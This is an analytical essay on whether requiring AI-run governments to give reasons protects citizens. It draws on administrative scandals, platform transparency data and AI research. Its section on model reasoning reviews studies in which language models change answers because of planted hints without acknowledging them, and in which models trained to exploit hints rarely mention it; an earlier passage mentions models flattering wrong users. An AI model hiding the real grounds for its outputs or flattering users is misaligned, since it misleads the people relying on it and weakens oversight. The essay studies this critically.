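Suppose a country's government runs on AI and is funded by revenue from automated mines and factories. It gives true, complete and readable reasons for every decision, and it answers anyone's questions honestly the same day. But the country holds no elections, and machines do the policing. People can't strike, because none of them work for the state or the companies that fund it, and they can't withhold taxes, because they don't pay any.

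Suppose a government announces that it will flood an inhabited valley to cool its data centres. It explains that the reservoir will raise national output by 2 per cent, that the valley's 9,000 residents will get equally good houses elsewhere, and that it gave no weight to their wish to stay. The residents fully understand this explanation, but they may still have no way to change the decision.

The residents can look for mistakes in the government's reasons. If the survey missed a better site ten miles upstream, they can point this out, and a government that acts on its stated reasons will move the reservoir. Giving reasons also commits the government to treating like cases alike, as Schauer argued, so it can't give the next valley worse houses without contradicting itself. Reasons therefore give even powerless people some influence, provided that the ruler wants to be accurate and consistent.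 But the residents' main complaint is that their wish to stay should count. The government knows about that wish, gives it no weight, and will openly say so, which leaves the residents no mistake to correct.

A court could give them only limited help. If a law protected inhabited valleys, a judge could annul the decision. But the government makes the laws, and it could repeal that one the following week and fully explain why. A judgment also has no effect unless someone carries it out.

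The example removes every form of leverage at once, whereas in the gradual disempowerment thesis, people keep voting long after the state has stopped depending on their work and taxes. The vote is not enough by itself, because an election changes what a government does only if officials obey the winner, and it remains safe only if some of them would refuse to help a loser who ignored the result. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on this capacity for internal resistance. Officials with different perspectives and incentives fight over decisions, and the American founders assumed that this friction would help check concentrated authority, an assumption that algorithmic governance undermines.

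Written reasons are a poor substitute for an official who can refuse an unlawful order, because she can stop it before it takes effect, while people read the published reasons only after someone has given the order. But officials also obstruct good orders, and a newly elected council that wanted the buses might welcome a budget system that didn't delay them.

Social media companies are a milder, real example of institutions that give people reasons but no vote. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary and help justify how Meta uses its power over public speech. But they don't justify Meta having that power, since no political community gave it to the company, and "procedural polish cannot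 substitute for public authorship". Users have some leverage over platforms because they can leave or press governments to regulate them, but they would have it without the board's opinions.

Abiri also argues that giving reasons might itself create leverage. He draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when an authority explains them intelligibly. Voluntary compliance depends partly on whether people think the authority is acting rightfully. A government that gave bad reasons would then meet resistance, which would push it to change course. This works only while the government needs people to comply. In the valley it doesn't, because machines build the dam and remove anyone who stays.

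Tyler's finding should also worry supporters of the duty to give reasons. If a good explanation makes people more willing to accept an unfavourable decision, explanations might keep them content while they lose their leverage.

A country where people can vote and strike but the government never explains anything would be preferable to the valley. Its people would often use their power badly, and might punish the wrong minister for a failure they didn't understand. But they could refuse to work until the government explained itself, whereas the people in the valley can't use explanations to get a vote.

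Reasons therefore cannot replace the leverage that people had from being needed. They are most valuable while people still have that leverage, because they can reveal that people are about to lose it. Other arrangements, such as elections that bind the government and human officials who can refuse, are needed to make Premise 5 true.

### The Chancellor Trap

A ruler with full legal power to redirect an institution may still be unable to do so. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, distinguishes *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern, which depends on handling information. In a large administration, this capacity tends to pass to whoever selects the facts, routes the documents and drafts the decisions, while the ruler keeps the title and goes on signing. Niu argues that AI systems that search, summarise and draft are moving into the position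 that chancellors and secretaries held in imperial China, and draws on three cases from that history.

The first comes from the Qin court in the third century BCE. The chancellor, Zhao Gao, presented the Second Emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. Niu reads this as a test of loyalty that showed every official they could be punished for telling the truth, so that reliable information stopped reaching the emperor. The proposed modern parallel is a language model trained on people's ratings of its answers, which may learn to agree with users who are wrong. The parallel is loose, because Zhao Gao frightened officials into contradicting what the emperor could see for himself, while a flattering model confirms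 what its user already believes.

In the Tang dynasty, control passed to the people who carried the messages. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could, so they had eunuchs of the inner court carry them. These eunuchs, the Commissioners for Privy Affairs, gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. They did not always need to falsify anything. If a report of famine reached the emperor after he had approved a military campaign, he could not use it in making that decision. Niu compares the commissioners to software that searches an archive and passes only the closest matches to a language model. The user sees those documents and can't tell what the search left out.

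The founder of the Ming dynasty abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to take all executive power himself, but the paperwork was too much for one person. The secretaries of a new Grand Secretariat read the incoming documents and attached a proposed reply to each. The emperor could approve the draft with a stroke of the brush, or work through the matter from the beginning and write his own reply in vermilion ink. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. An official who signs an AI system's drafts without reading them closely is in a similar position.

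Niu chose the cases because each isolates one bottleneck, and offers them as templates for a mechanism. They show that control can move this way, but not how often it does. A different selection might have included emperors who overruled their secretaries. The historians were also not neutral. Sima Qian, who recorded the story of the deer, wrote about a century later under the dynasty that replaced the Qin.

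The Ming case is the most troubling for a duty to give reasons. A fluent draft that cited the right precedents was harder to reject, so requiring the secretaries to state their grounds on every slip might have made them more powerful. In the imaginary city, the budget system could send the council three transport plans with excellent reasons for each, and the councillors might not think to ask why all three leave out the outer districts.

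Niu finds the same pattern in the Dutch childcare benefits and Robodebt scandals. Dutch officers could in theory review each file themselves, but families the risk model had flagged based on factors such as dual nationality found it almost impossible to overcome the label. Robodebt made benefit recipients prove they did not owe the money. Niu thinks this shielded the cabinet from the effects of its policy until the scale of the injustice forced a public inquiry.

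Niu ran a statistical study of ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024 to see whether this happens more widely. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public notices them, governments that put more services online should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu checked whether the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from press reports and other public sources, listed any incident for a country in a given year, and compared the result with the country's score the year before on the United Nations' Online Service Index. The analysis used changes within each country so that lasting differences between countries would not drive the result.

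Across 80 country-years, a higher index was associated with a lower chance of a recorded incident. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, corresponds to a chance about ten percentage points lower (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498), but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second model gave a result significant at the 5 per cent level (−6.337, standard error 3.190). That model can use only countries that had some years with an incident and some without, which left six countries and 48 observations.

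The index did not predict the number of incidents per million inhabitants (−0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu infers that digital administration makes failures less likely to become public but does not reduce their scale once they do. The test of incidents per million is hard to interpret because it is supposed to cover only cases in which an incident had come to light, yet it has the same 80 observations as the full panel.

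Niu fairly calls the study a plausibility probe. With so few countries, the standard errors are unreliable. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the data contain fewer real changes than 80 observations suggest. The database also includes failures by companies, and it isn't obvious how a ministry's online services would prevent news coverage of a company's faulty chatbot.

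A more basic problem is that the public record includes only the failures that people discovered. As Niu acknowledges, the record is equally empty whether a government prevents failures or hides them. The two welfare scandals prove that harm can build up without being recorded, but they can't show how common this is, because only the cases that eventually came out can be found.

The same problem limits what residents can learn from results. If the city reports no wrongful benefit refusals, they can't tell whether it makes none or records none. Better-written reasons from the same office would not be enough to tell, but an auditor could find out by visiting a random sample of rejected applicants.

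One of Niu's four proposed counter-measures would extend the duty to give reasons to material the decision-maker never saw. For each consequential decision, the system would record which documents it used, which it found but excluded, and which it cut for length, with a standard code for each exclusion, such as redundancy or the wrong jurisdiction. The council could see from a similar record of rejected options that the system had dropped the outer districts before it drew up any plans.

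The other measures would make approval harder and disagreement more routine. Officials would have to inspect the evidence or write down their own grounds before approving a high-stakes draft, and each draft would come with a case against it and a record of how the dispute was resolved. A safety team independent of the system's developers would have the power to block its release, whereas the rest of the measures mostly give people better information. Niu expects that organisations under time pressure will avoid such delays unless regulation or public procurement rules impose them. The city would also have to hire someone who understands transport budgets, because all the officials who understood them have retired.

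## Explaining one decision and understanding the whole system

If the city hired someone who understood transport budgets, she could explain one plan to the council. But benefit offices and tax authorities decide hundreds of thousands of cases a year. Premise 2 assumes that true reasons for each case together provide institutional legibility, meaning that people can understand the institution's aims, the grounds for its decisions and how those decisions combine.

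### 6,000 refusals that no letter mentions

A hypothetical agency decides 200,000 housing benefit claims a year using a model that refuses 8 per cent of them, or 16,000. In January the supplier updates the model, and over the following year refusals rise to 11 per cent, or 22,000, although the same kinds of people are claiming. Everyone who is refused gets a clear, accurate letter. One woman learns from hers that she sent bank statements for two months when the agency needed three, and that it would have paid her if she had sent the third. This is the actual reason for her refusal, and she can act on it.

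In December, the old model would have accepted two months of evidence. She can't learn this from her letter, because it gives only the rule the agency applied to her. It also doesn't show that the agency refused 6,000 more people than the year before, or who chose that increase. Possibly nobody chose it explicitly. An engineer at the supplier tightened the evidence rule to meet a target for mistaken payments, and a manager at the agency approved the new version.

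The 6,000 is also a net figure. It would be the same if the agency had refused 9,000 people it used to pay and paid 3,000 it used to refuse. To find out who lost, someone would have to run both models on the same claims.

An adviser who helps 50 claimants a year would expect four refusals under the old model and five or six under the new one, a difference well within normal yearly variation. A national charity that helped 5,000 would expect 400 and then 550, far too large a rise to be chance. But most people go to a charity only after a refusal, so it rarely sees the people the agency paid, and an increase in refused claimants might only mean that more people had heard of the charity.

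Someone could collect all the letters in one place, as the European Union does with online platforms' reasons for removing posts. If the agency labelled each letter with the ground for refusal, anyone could then see that refusals for missing bank statements had risen from 3,000 to 9,000. They still couldn't see who had chosen the change, what the agency hoped to gain from it, or how many of the extra refusals were right. Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands, because true reasons show the overall pattern only if someone compiles them, and they leave out some of what people need to know.

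### Dependence on experts

The political theorist Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* (2025) that better explanations of individual decisions would not solve this. She judges each kind of explanation by the power it gives people over each other. A counterfactual explanation may help a claimant get what she wants, but she can only follow the advice or ignore it. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as keep appointments, stop drinking or move house. They would have little choice but to comply, without knowing why any of it mattered, and the state would gain power over their private lives. Each family that complied would also fit the model's pattern better, which would make the model more accurate and harder to reform.

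Human social workers also give parents instructions. Pamuk thinks automated instructions are worse because parents can argue with a social worker, whose demands are also more likely to make sense to them. But that depends on the social worker, and a parent who faces an overworked one with a checklist may not notice much difference.

Technical transparency fails in another way, by giving people a lot of information they can't use. When a tool approximates a model with a simpler one, someone has to decide which parts to match closely. Ordinary readers then need an expert to interpret the result. Officials often don't understand the systems either, so they hire outside experts, often from the companies that designed the tools. These experts end up deciding what counts as bias and how much to tell the public, even though voters can't remove them.

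Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, had already questioned the assumption that seeing inside a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to control. They describe ten ways this can fail. An organisation can hide an incriminating record among hundreds of reams of harmless printouts. Officials or companies that nobody can shame may carry on after they are exposed. Even complete access may not let a system's makers understand it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers couldn't say precisely where the problem arose.

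Disclosures also go out of date. Ananny and Crawford point out that even the source code, with all the training and test data, gives only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing. Anything the invented agency published in December would describe a model it no longer uses. Ananny and Crawford add that people learn how a complex system behaves by experimenting with it, which suggests a simple remedy: the agency could give charities a test copy of each version. A charity that ran the same thousand made-up claims through the old and new versions would see the refusals rise, without needing to understand the model's weights.

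### Justifying the system

Pamuk wants officials to give explanations that are public, normative and systemic, meaning that the public can follow them, they defend the officials' choices by appeal to values, and they cover the whole system of data, model, rules and staff. She lists five things an authority could justify: the decision in one case, the rule behind it, the goal the system pursues, how well its makers trained it for that goal, and its effects across society. Existing explanation tools deal with the single case and the rule. She would put most of the effort into the goal, the training and the effects, because that is where people make political choices.

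One of her cases comes from Britain in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. It replaced them with an algorithm that didn't use machine learning and predicted grades from each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40 per cent of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools had their grades reduced the most. From a counterfactual explanation, such a pupil would have learned that she needed a higher rank. The government instead explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and people could trace the losses at state schools to that choice. They protested, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

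Pamuk thinks the case also counts against Lazar's procedural tests. The algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. People rejected it because they thought it unfair that private schools had benefited again. She concludes that citizens should be able to set the standard they use to judge such a system, as they do with a budget, and not only check that it complies with existing law.

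The grading case was unusually favourable, though, because a whole year group received its grades together and could compare them with teachers' predictions. The housing claimants get their decisions one by one over twelve months. Pamuk accepts that system-level reasons will achieve little without an engaged public and some way of punishing officials. Experts are also still needed to calculate which schools lost out, but voters can reject the system's goal without being able to check that calculation.

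### The case for individual rights

A person who receives reasons for a decision can check them against what she knows about her own life, an advantage that no system-level account can replace. If an agency merges the files of two people with the same name, its error rate barely changes, but both people can see from their letters that something is wrong. They also have a stronger motive than any auditor to pursue the error.

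Claims about a whole system are often built from individual cases. In Denmark, an algorithm called Model Abroad uses nationality, among other things, to look for people who have left the country while still claiming benefits. According to Fortune (2024), Amnesty International found that 90 per cent of the cases officials opened because of the algorithm were not fraud. No one could have learned this from the letter about her own case, but the figure was calculated from findings in individual cases, and the people cleared knew from the start that they had not committed fraud.

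The 90 per cent figure is hard to judge without context that only a system-level account can give, such as how often random checks find fraud. If random checks also found fraud in one case out of ten, the algorithm would be useless, and officials would be investigating foreigners for no benefit. If they found it in one case out of a thousand, the algorithm would be a hundred times better than chance, and people would have to decide whether that excused the use of nationality. Amnesty thinks it does not, and wants a ban on using such data.

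### How Robodebt came to light

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how each kind of information can be useful. Officials spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the earnings she had reported each fortnight. Suppose she earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging assigns her an income of 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing, so she appears to owe money.

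According to The New Daily (2023), lawyers had advised in 2014 that this would not be legal, but the government launched the scheme in 2015 anyway. Claimants' appeals first exposed the fault. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal decides such cases afresh and can consider evidence the agency never had. The Labor minister Bill Shorten has said that its members were questioning income averaging by 2016. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful.

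The tribunal eventually ruled against averaging in 424 cases. Another 114 decisions accepted it, but a Royal Commission later found that these had not considered the relevant law, The Canberra Times reports. The tribunal had therefore identified the fault and explained it hundreds of times while reviewing individual cases. Yet the scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By the end it had wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, or roughly 700 people for every tribunal decision on averaging. Several people took their own lives while officials were pursuing them for false debts.

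The department that ran the scheme rejected Carney's reasoning and kept averaging, but it never appealed his decisions to the tribunal's second tier, so they stayed out of public view. The manager of its appeals branch told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, though that is fewer than three per person a month. *Learning from merits review* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2024) quotes the commission's finding that neither of the departments responsible had a system for reviewing these decisions, noting the legal principles in them or bringing important ones to senior officials.

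The commissioner also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), so this was more than an oversight. Outsiders had trouble getting the reasons for the system as a whole. In 2017, Justin Warren, a technology expert, requested documents about the decision to set it up. Years later, the tribunal released only one of the twelve still in dispute, according to Grata Fund, which supports public-interest litigation.

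The tribunal had the right answer but couldn't stop the department from issuing more notices. Those who might have stopped them, such as journalists and legislators, didn't know how often the tribunal had given that answer. If the department had been obliged to publish its averaging rule and the number of times it had lost on it, journalists and legislators would have had good grounds to challenge the scheme in 2017. That count would still have depended on people appealing their own notices.

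The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated systems in plain language and open the rules to independent experts, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions on benefits. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026, Kate Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, was still calling for a law to govern automated decisions.

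Agencies have also been slow to learn from the tribunal. The Ombudsman examined four agencies that account for about 96 per cent of the tribunal's cases, and none had a public strategy for learning from its decisions. In August 2024 a tribunal decision cast doubt on how the social services department interpreted the law. This time the department at least made its disagreement public, announcing in October that it would review some old debts using its own interpretation.

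### What system-level reasons would contain

For the invented housing agency, an adequate account of the update might look like this.

| What the agency publishes | Its entry for the year after the update |
|---|---|
| Objectives and trade-offs | The aim was to cut mistaken payments. The agency correctly refused 3,500 more people, and wrongly refused 2,500 more. |
| Error rates by group | 15 per cent of refusals went to people who were entitled to the benefit, up from 5 per cent. The rate was 25 per cent for claimants under 25 and 10 per cent for everyone else. |
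| Changes since the last version | The model requires three months of bank statements instead of two. Refusals rose from 16,000 to 22,000. |
| Share of decisions delegated | The model decided 170,000 claims alone. Officials decided 30,000 after seeing its recommendation, and departed from it in 600. |
| Who may alter each | The minister sets the aim. The agency's director approves new versions, decides which claims officials handle and chooses the groups for error reports. The supplier can change evidence rules between versions. |

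The first entry lets people debate the software update as a political question. Some would accept 2,500 wrongful refusals to prevent 3,500 mistaken payments, and others would be appalled.

The agency can't estimate its error rates from appeals, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. It needs auditors to decide a random sample of claims again, including approved ones, without seeing the model's answer. The choice of groups also matters. Young claimants suffer most here because many have only recently opened a bank account, and an agency that reported errors only by sex could miss this.

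Officials have most reason to leave the last entry vague. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between people and software. They argue that such sinks result from choices about the technology and the institution, and that AI does not make them inevitable. They want clear lines of human responsibility that lead back to elected officials, and staff who can verify that the system works. The supplier's power to change evidence rules between versions is such a sink, because voters cannot hold the engineer who uses it accountable. Once the agency has published that the supplier holds this power, someone can ask the director to take it back.

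### Registers and impact assessments

Two existing instruments provide parts of such an account. An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses, usually with a short description of each. An impact assessment is an agency's study of the harm a system might do, normally carried out before launch.

No one can tell from a register alone how complete it is, because unregistered systems don't appear in it. Someone has to count the systems independently. Pamuk cites a 2020 survey which found that 45 per cent of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine learning, and a register can be checked against a count like that. An entry can also be accurate but leave out what matters about a system, as "Compares reported earnings with tax records" would have done for Robodebt.

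Impact assessments can also fail simply because nobody does them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that the tax authorities did not assess the human rights risks before they started using the model. Even a careful assessment describes the system as it was at launch. The housing agency could have published an honest assessment based on the old 8 per cent and never looked at it again.

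Allegheny County in Pennsylvania went well beyond either instrument. When a caller reports concerns about a child, the county's Family Screening Tool scores the risk to that child, and staff use the score and their own judgment to decide whether to send an investigator. The county published much of its data and its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the staff at work.

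Most of the people who used this material were academics, and they disagreed. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and an evaluation the county commissioned found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, and found that staff had reduced these disparities only because they distrusted the tool. Another critic argued that it discriminates against the poor. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended their goals in a public forum where the families most affected could respond.

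Part of this disagreement may be only apparent, because staff can keep a tool's skewed scores from producing skewed decisions by overruling the worst of them. In that case, the county's openness was more useful than Pamuk allows, because it let outsiders discover that staff were correcting the tool. Anyone proposing to automate those jobs would need to know that. But Allegheny is a single county that volunteered for scrutiny, and even there, publication did not lead to a public decision about the tool's purpose.

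### When nobody decided the result

Even if every agency published a full account of its own system, some results would remain unexplained because several institutions produced them together. The Dutch childcare benefits affair was partly an example of this. The tax office pursued parents under an "all or nothing" approach, which could mean repaying the entire allowance. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes an inquiry that criticised the country's highest administrative court for continuing to approve this approach after its disastrous consequences were known. According to NL Times' *Courts failed to protect victims in childcare allowance scandal, judges say*, judges who examined their own part in the affair blamed legal tunnel vision.

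Dutch legislators asked the Venice Commission, which gives European states constitutional advice, why checks and balances had worked so badly that "the citizen was crushed in the middle". The Venice Commission (2021) replied that the failings were systemic and involved all branches of government, although it thought the country's safeguards had worked in the end. Each branch could have given a reason for its own part. Tax officials could have cited fraud and the rules, and judges could have cited the law as they understood it. But none of them had decided to ruin thousands of families, so none could have given a reason for doing it.

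One remedy is a channel for judges to alert the other branches to problems in a scheme, which I-CONnect discusses in connection with the commission's opinion. This helps when somebody can see a fault, but in the imaginary city there may be none to see. Suppose the budget system rejects the evening buses because almost nobody in the outer districts travels after six. Almost nobody travels then because scheduling software at the hospital and the warehouses gives evening shifts to people who live elsewhere. The software does so because workers from the outer districts can't get home at night.

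Even if the council, the hospital and the warehouses all published true and complete reasons for their decisions, no single document would explain why people in the outer districts don't work evenings. A resident who compared the documents might work it out. She would then have to persuade the council to run nearly empty buses for several months, until the employers had a reason to change their rotas.

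## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Premise 3 is that decisions are actually made for the reasons stated. If the published reasons of the council, the hospital and the warehouses had played no part in their decisions, a resident who compared them would learn little. Researchers have tested this premise on individual people, on companies that must give reasons in bulk, and on AI systems, and much of what they found is discouraging.

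### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people gave wrong accounts of why they had acted. In one, the experimenters laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked why, people mentioned qualities such as the knit, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

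Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation work out a plausible cause, much as a stranger watching them would, instead of looking inward. The explanation people give is right when that cause is the real one, which may be most of the time. It goes wrong when the real cause is something that people don't regard as a reason, such as the position of a stocking or, in a benefits office, a claimant's accent.

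In a 2005 study of what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught no more than about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time they sincerely explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details found only in the photograph they had rejected, in one case the woman's earrings.

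The experiments involved quick choices that mattered to nobody. An official who spends an afternoon on a housing claim with the rules open beside her may well reach her conclusion by working through them, and the experiments don't measure how often she would be wrong about her own reasons. But they do show that people can sincerely give false reasons, and a duty that relied on catching officials who lie would miss these.

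### Boilerplate by the billion

The European Union's Digital Services Act has created the largest collection of stated reasons. An online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automation, which law or contract term the content broke, and why. The platform must also file each statement, without personal data, in a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second.

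People could not write reasons at that rate, and software makes many of the decisions. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping and TikTok had filed 69 per cent of them, and both reported that most or all of their decisions were fully automated. In 99.8 per cent of all the statements, the platform said that the content broke its own terms of service, and in 0.2 per cent that it broke the law.

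The 99.8 per cent figure doesn't measure boilerplate, because a company's terms can contain a specific rule, such as a ban on selling knives. Platforms are vague when they have to say which rule they applied. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) audited all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83 per cent of its statements, and the keyword was always "other". The company said it had not finished matching its rules to the database's list. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) cite later research that found platforms' free-text explanations were often formulaic and that nearly half the platforms added nothing meaningful to the compulsory category label.

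Ranucci and colleagues partly blame the form. A platform must choose one of seventeen categories, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The subcategories of this last one include age restrictions, although the form has a separate category for the protection of minors. Everything a platform forbids also violates its terms, so a company could choose the catch-all every time without making a false statement.

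Boilerplate is therefore seldom false, which makes it hard to test. "Your post broke our rules" is accurate whether the software reacted to bare skin or a swear word, and no later decision could contradict it. The database also omits posts to protect users' privacy, so outsiders can't check even a specific reason against the post it describes.

Trujillo and colleagues found that some of the statements conflict with the transparency reports that the same companies publish. X stated in every filing that it had used no automation, but in its transparency report it attributed 74.3 per cent of about two million actions against accounts to automated means. TikTok gave the share of removals that were automated as 95 per cent in its filings and 45 per cent in its report. X also labelled 99.8 per cent of the material it acted on as synthetic media, a category meant for material such as AI-generated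 images, but it reported that 95 per cent of its actions against accounts were for spam and manipulation of the platform.

The reports and the filings cover periods that only partly overlap, and since both come from the companies, outsiders cannot tell which is right. The data are also from the database's first months, when companies were still adapting their systems, and a user may have received a fuller explanation than the one on file. Even so, some of these companies gave contradictory accounts of their own decisions despite a legal duty, a public record and oversight by a regulator. The European Commission has since matched the database's categories to those in the transparency reports so that anyone can repeat this comparison.

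### What a model's reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to be what a duty to give reasons requires. A chain of thought is a faithful explanation if it reports the factors that determined the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a factor that changes the answer and checking whether the chain of thought reports it.

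In a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

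Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and others said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Hints changed 10,276 answers. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

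When the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, the chain of thought acknowledged it 79.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent for the model's supposed earlier answer. The last two influences are the most likely to occur in a government office. The planning system that refuses buildings because they resemble earlier refusals, and then cites the height limit, also leaves out what influenced its decision.

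DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, nearly twice its figure in Anthropic's, but this is not evidence of improvement. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the experiments, and the standard for acknowledging a hint was broader. The standard strongly affects the score. Young's main figures come from an AI judge that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any text containing certain phrases and sent only the rest to AI judges. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, and raised the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. The two methods differ on a chain of thought that mentions that a professor favours answer C but argues for C entirely on other grounds.

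Someone who receives a decision would normally see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also describes the gap as information lost between the reasoning and the answer. But the models may have left out the hint simply because the prompt told them to select exactly one option, which gave them little reason to discuss what influenced them. Even so, the same omission could easily occur in a refusal letter, which is also a short text requested in a set format.

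Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints for 445 logic puzzles. The model reported harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If this holds more widely, stated reasons are most likely to omit the real ground when the outcome is correct and the person affected has little cause to complain. Training may add to the problem. When Anthropic's researchers trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a higher score, the models exploited the hint more but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its latest model had become harder to monitor.

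None of these percentages measures how often an AI system would misstate its reasons for refusing a benefit. Planted hints in exam questions are artificial, and the open-weight models Young tested are weaker than the best commercial systems of late 2026. A supervisor may also still find signs of misconduct in an incomplete chain of thought. But premise 3 requires the stated reasons to be generally the operative ones, and in the more favourable of these experiments nearly a third of the texts left out or played down a factor that had changed the answer.

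### When fluent reasons cost nothing

A careful three-page ruling used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had spent time on the case, because it was hard to write one without reading the file. Boilerplate was easy to write but also easy to recognise. A language model can produce three pages with the claimant's name, the dates of her employment and the relevant statute with almost no effort, so polish and detail no longer show that anyone has thought about her case.

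Nevada is trying this with appeals over unemployment benefits. A state employee called a referee hears both sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. Under the new process, a Google AI tool reads the evidence from the hearing, checks it against state law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials say the tool can produce a ruling in 5 minutes and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, a case takes from 10 minutes to several hours. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The head of the agency says his staff have fixed both faults.

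A man might say he resigned because his employer stopped paying him for overtime. The referee may disbelieve the employer, who contradicted himself at the hearing, and decide for the man. The draft ruling also finds for the man, but because the employer filed his evidence late. If she signs it, lateness becomes the official reason for a decision she made on other grounds. Another referee might have formed no view of her own and adopt the draft's, and the signed ruling would look the same.

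The contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct 90 per cent of the time. That standard covers only the outcome, so a tool could meet it while giving reasons that had nothing to do with how it, or the referee, reached the decision.

The appeals process makes false reasons especially hard to correct in this system. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* quotes a legal aid lawyer, Elizabeth Carmona, who explains that a district court can't replace the referee's judgment on questions of fact with its own. The usual argument for this deference is that the referee heard the witnesses and weighed their testimony. If the referee signed a draft without weighing that testimony, the court would be deferring to a judgment nobody had made.

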